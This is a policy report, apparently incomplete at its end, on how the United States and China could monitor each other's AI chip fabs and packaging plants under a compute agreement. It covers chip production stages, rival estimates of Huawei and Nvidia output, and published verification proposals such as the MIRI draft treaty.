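# Reciprocal monitoring of chip factories and packaging plants under a US–China compute agreement

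## How AI chips are made and what an agreement would count

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit, count or monitor the computing power used for artificial intelligence. To check a limit, the United States and China would need a count of the new AI chips each side makes, and each has reason to doubt the other's count. Under one proposal, called reciprocal monitoring, each government would let the other, or a joint body, monitor its leading chip factories and the plants that package the chips. No agreement in force provides for such monitoring.

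In this report, an AI chip is a packaged accelerator for training or running AI models. It combines one or more logic dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and supply it to the dies. The word "chip" can also mean a bare die, and this ambiguity has already caused confusion about published shipment numbers. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, spoke of six million Blackwell processors shipped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, points out that he was counting dies and that each package holds two, so the number of packages was three million. If an agreement didn't say which unit it counts, the two countries could easily end up disputing totals that differ by a factor of two.

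### From blank wafer to server

Production begins when a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, puts a blank wafer into its line. This is called a wafer start, and the industry usually states capacity in wafer starts per month. Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and etching tools cut the pattern into the material underneath. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers. Most AI chips come from a foundry, a company that runs fabs for other firms' designs. The foundry's production software logs each batch of wafers as it moves from tool to tool.

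Wafers are easy to count, but many of them have nothing to do with AI. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an industry estimate that AI will take roughly 60% of the 3-nanometre output of TSMC, the dominant foundry, in 2026. Phone chips and other products take the rest. Neighbouring generations of TSMC's process also share 85–90% of their tools, so an inspector could not tell what a line is making from its equipment alone. The inspector would also need the product code for each batch, or some way of recognising the die.

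When a wafer leaves the line, a tester touches fine probes to each die and records which ones work. The share that work is the yield, and it loosens the link between wafers in and chips out. If defects fall at random with a uniform density D, a die of area A escapes them with a probability of about

Y = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI gives an example based on a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the defect density D is about 0.0026 defects per mm², and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same density. A standard 300 mm wafer has the area for at most 88 dies of that size, and fewer fit in practice because rectangles do not fill a circle. One wafer would therefore give fewer than 11 good dies at a 12% yield and fewer than 62 at 70%.

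Real yields may differ by as much. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5–20% for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, against a likely 60–80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. These are outsiders' figures from 2025, and yields tend to rise as a line matures. With a range of 5–20%, even an exact count of Chinese AI wafers would leave the number of good dies uncertain by a factor of four. The foundry, or the test company it hires, holds a map of good and bad dies for every wafer, which would settle the number.

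A saw or laser then cuts the wafer, which seldom leaves a clean room, into dozens of dies that travel in trays and can sit in storage for a year or more before packaging. The plant's inventory records how many good dies it shipped, kept and scrapped. A company can build AI chips from stockpiled dies made abroad. A teardown of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large quantities of both. Inspectors who watched only Chinese fabs would have seen no wafer starts for those chips.

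HBM comes from a separate supply chain of memory makers. They make ordinary memory dies on wafers, etch vertical holes through the silicon, fill the holes with copper, thin the wafers to tens of micrometres, cut them, and bond the dies into stacks, typically eight or twelve high. Each memory maker has a count of the wafers it assigned to HBM and the stacks that passed inspection. The number of stacks alone can mislead because stacks vary in height. For example, Huawei lists its Ascend 950DT with 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI thinks both versions have four stacks, with eight layers per stack in the smaller version and twelve in the larger.

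Wafer counts are hard to compare with counts of finished chips because production takes months. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished AI chip. It also treats published capacity figures as the rate reached by December, not the average for the year. Together, these two adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei could build in 2026 from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. While a plant is expanding quickly, wafer and chip declarations for the same calendar year should therefore not be expected to match, and a mismatch is poor evidence of cheating until inspectors have accounted for the delay.

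In advanced packaging, a plant mounts logic dies and HBM on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring, and seals them into one unit. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. A logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in a package. Nvidia's B300, the flagship of its Blackwell generation, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The packaging plant has records of the dies and stacks that arrived, the packages that left and the ones that failed.

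Those records allow a check that no earlier step offers. Output cannot exceed what the scarcest input permits, so for a chip built like the B300

finished chips ≤ packaging yield × min(good dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging capacity)

Suppose a plant with spare capacity receives 1,000 good dies and 3,200 stacks. The memory is enough for 400 packages. At a packaging yield of 80%, which Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, 320 of them work. An inspector who reads a declaration of 320 chips should therefore find 80 failed packages and 200 unused dies. If the dies are missing, the plant's operator needs to account for them.

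The packaging plant is also the first place where inspectors can tell some products apart. Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, so counting logic dies would not distinguish them. The H100 is packaged with five HBM stacks, and the H200 with six of a newer type.

After packaging, the packaging company or a contract test house runs each chip under power, rejects the failures and sorts the rest into grades. It keeps the results and usually shares them with the designer. The most sensible definition of "chips produced" is the number of packages that pass this test, because earlier counts include parts that will never become working chips and later counts depend on who has bought what.

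The last step is to mount the chips in servers. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* holds eight, and its *DGX GB300*, a full rack, holds 72. Records are scattered at this stage because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers, often far from the packaging plant. Ownership can be hard to follow even earlier in production. For example, Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, but the chip company Broadcom orders them from TSMC and sells the finished product to Google.

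### Why the number of chips is not enough

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspections of chip factories could establish how many chips are made and what kind they are. An agreement needs both facts, because a cap of one million chips would allow very different amounts of computing power to a country that makes B300s and a country that makes Ascends.

Analysts deal with this by converting every chip into multiples of a reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the Nvidia H100, first shipped in 2022. The method divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. It counts only "dense" operations, which excludes the higher figures that manufacturers quote for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

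The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists an eight-chip B300 server at 36,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 4,500 trillion per chip. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion. One B300 is therefore equal to 2.27 H100s, and 100,000 B300s come to about 227,000 H100-equivalents. Conversely, one H100 is 0.44 of a B300-equivalent.

The number of H100s that a B300 counts as depends heavily on the choice of 8-bit arithmetic. Unlike the H100, a B300 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise, at 13,500 trillion operations per second. Comparing that speed with the H100's 8-bit speed makes a B300 equal to 6.8 H100s. US export controls use total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, and on that measure the ratio is 3.4. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress preferred the 8-bit comparison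 for most purposes because it judged that AI companies had not yet learned to exploit 4-bit arithmetic at scale. That could change during the life of an agreement.

The choice would also favour one side or the other. The figures below, from Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, compare the B300 with the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to ship in late 2026.

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | 950DTs per B300 |
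|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 13,500 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 6.75 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 4,500 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |

Under a cap written in B300-equivalents, China could build more than three times as many 950DTs if the unit were based on 4-bit performance as it could if the unit were based on memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is a reasonable basis because it often limits how fast a chip runs a finished model. The H100-equivalent ignores it, so an H200 counts as exactly 1.0 even though it moves data about 40% faster than an H100. None of these measures accounts for software, where Huawei is well behind. Negotiators would probably have to accept a crude unit and set its definition in the agreement.

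The two countries would have to define the unit as a number, because the name of a chip is not precise enough. NVIDIA's specifications imply 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for each B300 in the eight-chip server and 15,000 trillion in the 72-chip rack. Published estimates also depend on the measure used. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) cited B300-equivalents from the Institute for Progress. The institute's October 2025 figures are based on total processing performance and count five Ascend 910Cs as one B300, whereas under the 8-bit rule only about three would equal one B300.

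The agreement would also have to define which chips to convert. Notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but also say that designs will change. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably already uses a slower kind of memory instead of HBM, according to Epoch AI, although it has the same logic die as the 950DT. A definition that required HBM would exclude the 950PR, so the agreement would also need a performance threshold.

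### Existing stock, new production and use

An agreement might count the chips a country already has, the chips it makes from now on, or the work its chips do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers all three. Under it, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies help to find existing chips, monitors follow new ones through the supply chain, and inspectors in data centres check what the chips are running.

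Stock and production are linked by simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + production + imports − exports − chips retired

Factory monitoring measures only production. It misses the chips a country already had when monitoring began, smuggled imports, and the output of undeclared fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats hidden capacity as a separate problem from tracking new chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a fuller accounting system, in which states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, along with the machines that make them.

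How chips are used is even harder to infer from a chip count. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s working at half their rated 8-bit speed would reach that total in under twelve days, but a count would not show whether they did so or spent the time answering customers' questions. It would only set an upper limit on the work the chips could have done.

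This section covers new production. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for starting with chips and their supply chain because the supply chain is narrow, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Growth in production is another reason to start there. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. If output kept growing at that pace under monitoring, the uncounted older chips would soon be a small part of the total. Under a strict cap, however, the less each side built, the longer its older chips would remain a large and uncertain share of its total.

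## What each side already knows about the other's chip output

Before any monitoring begins, public information about chip output is better for the US than for China. Most American-designed AI chips come from companies that publish their sales every quarter, whereas figures for Chinese output come mostly from analysts' models of what Chinese factories could make. Classified assessments may be better, but outsiders cannot check them.

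### Estimates for 2026

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told US senators in June that the United States would produce roughly 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. A note in the Institute for Progress paper behind these numbers defines US chips as those designed by US companies, wherever they are made. TSMC makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan and has begun to make some in Arizona, so "US-aligned" describes this output more accurately than "American".

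The institute reached 6.89 million by extrapolation. It put the stock of Nvidia chips at 3.34 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumed the stock would grow 2.3-fold in a year, which implies an increase of 4.34 million. It then divided this increase by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, to include Google, Amazon, AMD and other designers. The result already looks low. In its later study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, mainly Blackwell Ultras (the B300's generation) and the more powerful Rubin. If Nvidia's share of packaging is still 63%, US-aligned output will exceed nine million B300-equivalents.

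The two ends of the Huawei range come from forecasts that disagree about whether output would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had the highest of five estimates for 2025, at 146,000 B300-equivalents, but expected a fall to 62,000 in 2026. Bloomberg expected a rise from 95,000 to 160,000. Neither forecast includes other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. The institute adds 50% to account for them, based on one estimate by the research firm Bernstein.

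Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of its figure for Nvidia. The Institute for Progress counts five Ascend 910Cs, or 7.5 of the newer Ascend 950s, as equal to one B300. At that rate, the mix of Huawei chips in Epoch AI's estimate comes to about 230,000 B300-equivalents. Under Epoch AI's own 8-bit rule, it would be about 390,000.

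| Forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 | Published | B300-equivalents, by total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, as converted by the Institute for Progress | 2025 | 62,000 |
| Bloomberg, as converted by the Institute for Progress | 2025 | 160,000 |
| Epoch AI, all chips | 2026 | about 230,000 |
| Epoch AI, only chips with Chinese HBM | 2026 | about 32,000 |

Epoch AI's two figures differ sevenfold because so little of Huawei's memory is Chinese HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects 750,000 to use slower memory instead of HBM, 430,000 to use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, and 80,000 to use newly smuggled HBM. That leaves 240,000 with HBM made in China. Most of the gap between Epoch AI's forecast and the older ones comes from one product, the Ascend 950PR, which uses the slower memory. Without it, Epoch AI's total would be about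 130,000 B300-equivalents, well inside the range Feith quoted.

World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter also give a figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026. Epoch AI notes that this matches its own total, but the match is weaker support than it looks because both figures may come from one Huawei plan, which the company could miss. Half of Epoch AI's total is a production target of 750,000 for the 950PR, taken from Tom's Hardware, and the Wall Street Journal's sources mention the same number for the Ascend 950.

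Specialists disagree even about the range of published estimates of Huawei's chip output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 chips. Three months later, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption and described it as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI has since adopted 800,000 as its own figure for 2025.

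### Why the estimates of Chinese output differ

An estimate of logic dies starts from wafers:

good dies per year = wafers per month × 12 × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

Outsiders can work out the dies per wafer by opening a chip and measuring the die. They know the other terms much less well.

Public estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and finer by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these estimates conservative. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the whole country's advanced output at about 30,000 a month in 2025. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) cites a February report by Nikkei Asia that gives 20,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives 30,000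 to 50,000 for 2025, but that range covers every process of 22 nanometres and finer, so it is hard to reconcile with 45,000 at 7 nanometres. The press reports agree more closely on China's goals, which are 100,000 advanced wafers a month within a year or two and about half a million by 2030, but these goals are weak evidence of current output.

The share of wafers that goes to AI chips depends on business or political decisions and can change quickly. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share in 2025 because phone processors are smaller, so they yield better and make more commercial sense. They also calculated that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would soon be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. MForum.ru expects the Chinese state to divide the capacity among about twenty competing AI chip designers.

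Errors in these terms multiply. Suppose one analyst assumes 20,000 wafers a month, a 10% share for AI chips and a 5% yield, while another assumes 45,000 wafers, a 20% share and a 30% yield. The shares are invented, but the 5% is the low end of the estimates for Ascend chips, and the 30% is a rumoured figure for SMIC's 7-nanometre process that MForum.ru repeats. At 80 dies per wafer, about right for the large dies in a 910C, the first analyst calculates 96,000 good dies a year and the second 2.6 million. Each 910C needs two dies, so the estimates are equivalent to 48,000 and 1.3 million chips.

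An estimate based on SMIC alone could miss other fabs that make chips for Huawei. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs several fabs through a growing network of shell companies, and they cite reporting that these could together out-produce SMIC by 2026. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Feith refers to dozens of fabs that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei.

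HBM is the scarcest input, so it narrows the range considerably. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint. But they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The Institute for Progress estimates 275,000 chips from Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000 of a different model. All three estimates rely on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT and would be wrong if those figures were wrong. The institute uses SemiAnalysis's number of stacks, and Epoch AI uses its number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM. Epoch AI also has to assume what share of CXMT's HBM goes to Huawei, and uses 75% for 2026.

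Huawei also found a way around the limit. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues considered whether Chinese designers might switch to slower memory, but played the option down because such chips would be unsuitable for the leading language models. A few months later Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, probably with slower memory, for the part of the work where bandwidth matters least. Estimates based on the supply of one scarce component can be badly wrong once the manufacturer redesigns its chips to avoid using it.

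Foreign components also make China's chip output harder to estimate. To estimate smuggled HBM, Epoch AI looks at the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treats everything above the usual level as smuggling, and converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Bloomberg's projections for 2025 and 2026, as reported by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, include dies that Huawei already held in inventory, so they are not estimates of new Chinese production.

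Chinese industry leaders confirm that AI chips are in short supply but do not give production numbers. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at its September conference that it could not keep up with demand. According to World Journal, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028.

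The US government's published figures do not settle the matter. The Commerce Department was one of the five sources for the Institute for Progress' range of 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents for 2025. The bottom of that range corresponds to 200,000 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues had already dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as "significantly off the mark". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Moylan, June 2026) proposed that the department report to Congress every year on how many AI chips Chinese designers produce and which foundries make them. The reports would also cover the leading fabs' monthly capacity, the percentage devoted to AI chips, and the yield. These are nearly all the terms in the formula above. The proposal suggests that at least some members of Congress did not think they had reliable numbers, although intelligence agencies may know more than they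 publish.

### What is visible on the US-aligned side

Estimates of US-aligned output start from revenue that companies must report. Nvidia reported $68 billion of revenue from data-centre computing for the six months to July 2025. The Institute for Progress scaled this up to $154.7 billion for the financial year, assumed an average price of about $45,800 for a Blackwell chip, and obtained 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s. The assumed price is the main source of uncertainty, but a 10% error in it changes the count by only about 10%.

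Epoch AI also estimates the volume of Google's TPUs, using what Broadcom tells investors and a model of production costs and profit margins. Amazon has directly disclosed the volume of one of its chips, Trainium2. Epoch AI's sales database has no comparable disclosures for Huawei, so it combines outside analysts' estimates.

Outsiders still have to infer how Nvidia's revenue divides among its products. Epoch AI estimates this from remarks in earnings calls, press reports and analysts' price estimates. It concluded that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The division among customers is also guesswork. Epoch AI starts with analysts' figures, checks them against the customers' capital spending and adjusts them by hand, such as by raising Meta's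 share.

Sales also differ from production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and the other vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and that Epoch AI's headline totals leave out unsold inventory. An agreement that counts chips when they pass their final test would include that inventory, so its total would differ from the sales figures even if everyone reported honestly.

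According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had used public sources to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it assigned 1.12 million to China as a group, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Epoch AI thinks small cloud companies specialising in AI are probably the most important part of this last group.

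These figures measure the stock of chips, so they cannot show how many a plant made in a given month. They also do not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power, and Epoch AI assigns it to the cloud companies that own it. Location is even harder to establish. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* left smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's total. Epoch AI has since added a separate category for smuggled chips, and Feith cites an estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. The world total is based mainly on vendors' revenue, so it should already include smuggled Nvidia chips, though it attributes them to the wrong owner.

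Outsiders can only infer what Beijing knows about US-aligned output. Chinese officials can read the same accounts, earnings calls and analyst reports as Epoch AI, and can pay for the industry research that Epoch AI sees only in part. They probably know the annual total to within a few tens of per cent, and much less about individual products and customers. Even that margin of error covers a lot of chips. The institute's method gives 3.7 million Nvidia chips for 2025, and Epoch AI gives 4.5 million. The difference of 800,000 is as large as Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips Huawei made that year, and an Nvidia chip is several times as powerful as a Huawei chip.

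## Proposals for monitoring chip production

Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals to replace outside estimates of chip production with records from inside the supply chain. Most are meant to control how countries train AI models, with chip tracking as a step towards that. They differ in how closely factories would be monitored, and even the more detailed ones contain little about who would do the monitoring.

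### From a chip registry to the factory

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal to verify compliance with rules on AI training by monitoring the chips. It relies on a registry of AI chips, each with its own identifier. As Mauricio Baker describes the scheme in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors would check the registry by picking a random sample of the identifiers listed at a site and confirming that the operator could show them those chips.

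Random sampling needs surprisingly few checks. If M chips are missing out of N on the register, the number that inspectors must look for to have a probability p of noticing is about

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Baker gives this formula as a slight variant of Shavit's. Suppose a register lists five million chips and a state has secretly moved 10,000 of them. Inspectors would need only about 1,150 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But the sample comes from the register, so it cannot reveal unregistered chips. Detecting those requires knowing what the factories made.

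In Appendix G of the same paper, Baker proposes an accounting system under which states would report their chips and chipmaking machines to "some international organization". They could keep data-centre chips only at production, storage or destruction sites, in data centres, or, for a limited time, in transit between these places. Baker then categorises the ways of making chips in secret and lists measures for detecting each.

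| Violation | How Baker would detect it |
|---|---|
| Declared machines make more than the state reports | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; checks on the fab's purchases of materials; continuous monitoring of its gates for undeclared shipments |
| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Inspections to look for the machines; checks of the building against its declared design, to find secret rooms; checks on purchases of materials and machines; gate monitoring in both directions |
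| A fab is itself undeclared | Satellites and other national intelligence; checks on what suppliers sell; challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspect site |

Purchases appear in every row, so the design depends heavily on the companies that supply fabs. Baker suggests cameras and gate monitoring might extend to the suppliers the industry depends on most. This would be harder in China if fabs there came to rely on domestic toolmakers, because inspectors would then need access to those companies too.

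The two governments would also care about different rows. TSMC's fabs are publicly known, so Beijing would mostly want to know whether declared plants reported their full output. Washington would want to know that too, but it also has to worry about the fabs that Huawei reportedly runs through shell companies, which only the last row covers.

The nuclear record is also least reassuring on undeclared sites. Baker found that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned of such sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. If the same were true of undeclared fabs, a joint inspectorate would depend on what American and Chinese intelligence agencies chose to tell it.

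Baker tentatively calls the whole system highly reliable, and thinks some of its layers could each have at least a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. He bases this largely on how well similar measures worked at nuclear and missile sites, not on trials in fabs. His estimate of inspection costs assumes that inspectors could verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could be much higher if they had to interrupt it.

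Baker presents the appendix to show that such a system could exist and says it is "not a policy suggestion". The appendix does not specify which chips and equipment the rules would cover. It also has no measures for packaging plants, so an agreement that counts finished chips would have to add them.

### Inspections of fabs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten methods, including fab inspections, which national or international inspectors could carry out. The paper deals with unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, so a chip count would serve mainly as supporting evidence.

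The paper also describes ways to evade some of its methods. For example, customs records could reveal a surge in chip imports, but a country could avoid leaving such records by making its chips at home, which China is trying to do. This makes fab inspections important. The paper leaves open for future research what powers an inspecting institution should have and how countries would share control of it.

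Scher and Thiergart come closer to addressing reciprocal monitoring. They suggest reading their study as an answer to how the US and Chinese governments could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to one proposal, which would have the key plants register with a central verifier. Inspectors would then use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that each fab had the capacity it claimed and was not making or distributing chips without authorisation. Firms would document every transfer of components along the supply chain.

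Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as high, with less than a year of preparation. Their estimate is rough, and they assume strong political will for cooperation, so it gives little indication of how long the two governments would need to agree on access. Despite the bilateral framing, they do not specify in the entry on fabs whose inspectors would go in. They do suggest a small group of experts from each country for a related task, checking chip designs for hidden flaws. They leave many details of production tracking to future work.

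Two longer studies followed in July 2025. Ben Harack and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance* at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Baker and colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, both studies propose tracking chip production and keeping a registry of chip locations, but only Harack and colleagues include fab inspections. Such inspections are central to Baker's earlier proposal in Appendix G.

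### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The proposal most like a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, and its Article VI deals with chip production.

Article VI requires monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips. Tracking would run from fabrication until each chip was installed in a declared data centre. The article lists the production of HBM and logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, so it covers the stages that Appendix G leaves out. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the work under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

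If monitoring at a plant is not feasible or has not begun, the plant must stop making AI chips until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. This gives the host a strong reason to admit inspectors, because refusing would halt the plant's AI chip production. Inspectors would still need access during a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring to confirm that plants were making only other products or had closed.

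The draft also allows a limit on the total number of AI chips made each year, to stop a country from building up so much production capacity that it could leave the agreement and quickly pull ahead. The limit would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth. The Executive Council could set it only by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would both have to agree.

The voting rules could matter just as much for individual plants, because each member of the council can veto the technical body's decisions. Together with Article VI, this veto seems to let China block the reopening of a plant that supplies Nvidia, and the United States block the reopening of one that supplies Huawei. It might also let either country veto a finding that its own plant was not properly monitored. The draft would need a rule for disputes over individual plants. Otherwise, a country could use a disagreement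 about monitoring to close a rival's factory.

Sales of chipmaking equipment raise a similar problem. Transfers of AI chips between members would normally be approved, but transfers of the machines that make them would need the council's consensus, even within one country. A Chinese fab would therefore need American consent to buy a tool from a Chinese supplier, and an American fab would need Chinese consent for its own purchases. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule by pointing out that AI chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for many.

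Article VI leaves most of the practical questions to annexes that nobody has yet written. The annexes would define AI chips and production facilities, list the exact activities to monitor, and describe the monitoring methods. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly left the details of inspections to agreements between individual countries and the IAEA. But for chip factories, the annexes would contain much of what the two sides are likely to dispute. Scher and colleagues themselves say that chips are harder to monitor than missiles because their outward appearance reveals little about what they do.

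The draft is more specific about AI training than about factories. Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present and to approve any training run above a certain size. Article VI has no equivalent rule for fabs or packaging plants. It says the technical body will coordinate the monitoring, and according to the notes to the draft, the United States and China are expected to carry out their own verification in parallel. For Taiwan, the notes suggest a separate arrangement like the one that already allows nuclear inspections there.

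### How the proposals compare

In July 2026 Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Five of them, from 2024 and 2025, are described above. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Three of the eight include fab inspections, six include production tracking, and two include production caps.

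| Proposal | Fab inspections | Production tracking | Production cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Yes | No | No |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baker and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aguirre | No | Yes | No |
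| Miotti and colleagues | No | No | No |

The comparison's "No" for fab inspections in the MIRI draft is debatable, because Article VI requires monitoring of production plants and leaves the methods to an annex, which could well include inspections. The comparison also omits Shavit's scheme and Appendix G, so it slightly understates how often researchers have proposed putting inspectors in fabs.

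*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that chip tracking, limits on transfers and controls on fabs would together be technically sufficient today to bring new AI chips under control, because the supply chain is concentrated in a few places and governments could halt production if all else failed. The point about concentration fits the US-aligned supply chain better than the Chinese one. The paper counts only three makers of HBM and leaves out China's CXMT.

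The conclusion also assumes that each government carries out the measures properly. The paper explicitly excludes the question of how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, the problem that reciprocal monitoring is meant to solve. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, while acknowledging that these may prevent an agreement before any technical limit does.

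*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes monitoring chip fabrication to check that new chips do not improve in ways an agreement forbids. Inspectors could examine the designs or take finished chips apart. A few samples of each product might be enough for this, but they would not show how many chips a plant had made. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments keep the supply chain concentrated so that there are fewer plants to monitor, and let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. China already has its own advanced fabs, so this advice comes late for a US–China agreement.

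The more detailed provisions (Appendix G, Article VI and Scher and Thiergart's entries on chip production) do not specify whether American inspectors could enter a Chinese plant in return for Chinese access to plants that serve American designers. They also do not name the plants on either side or specify how large an error in the production count the parties would accept. The acceptable error could be a serious dispute, because on the forecasts for 2026, a 1% error in the count of US-aligned output would exceed the lowest figure for Huawei's entire production.

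These provisions also do not account for what each government knew about the other's chip production before the agreement. Scher and colleagues come closest to the issue in predicting that each side will assume the other is hiding chips. Article V of their draft would require each side to submit a register of its existing chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. But the draft treats the two sides' suspicions as alike, and the register would not show what the factories had made in earlier years. Article VI would give no additional access to a government that began with poor estimates of the other side's production.

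## Which plants would have to be covered

The agreement would have to cover the logic fabs, memory plants, packaging plants and final test sites used to make AI chips. The value of monitoring each stage depends on how many plants it has, what share of AI chips passes through them, whether inspectors can tell those chips from the plants' other products, and how quickly a company could move the work elsewhere.

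### Logic fabs

Very few fabs make the logic dies for US-aligned chips. *If Anyone Builds It* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. It also notes that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

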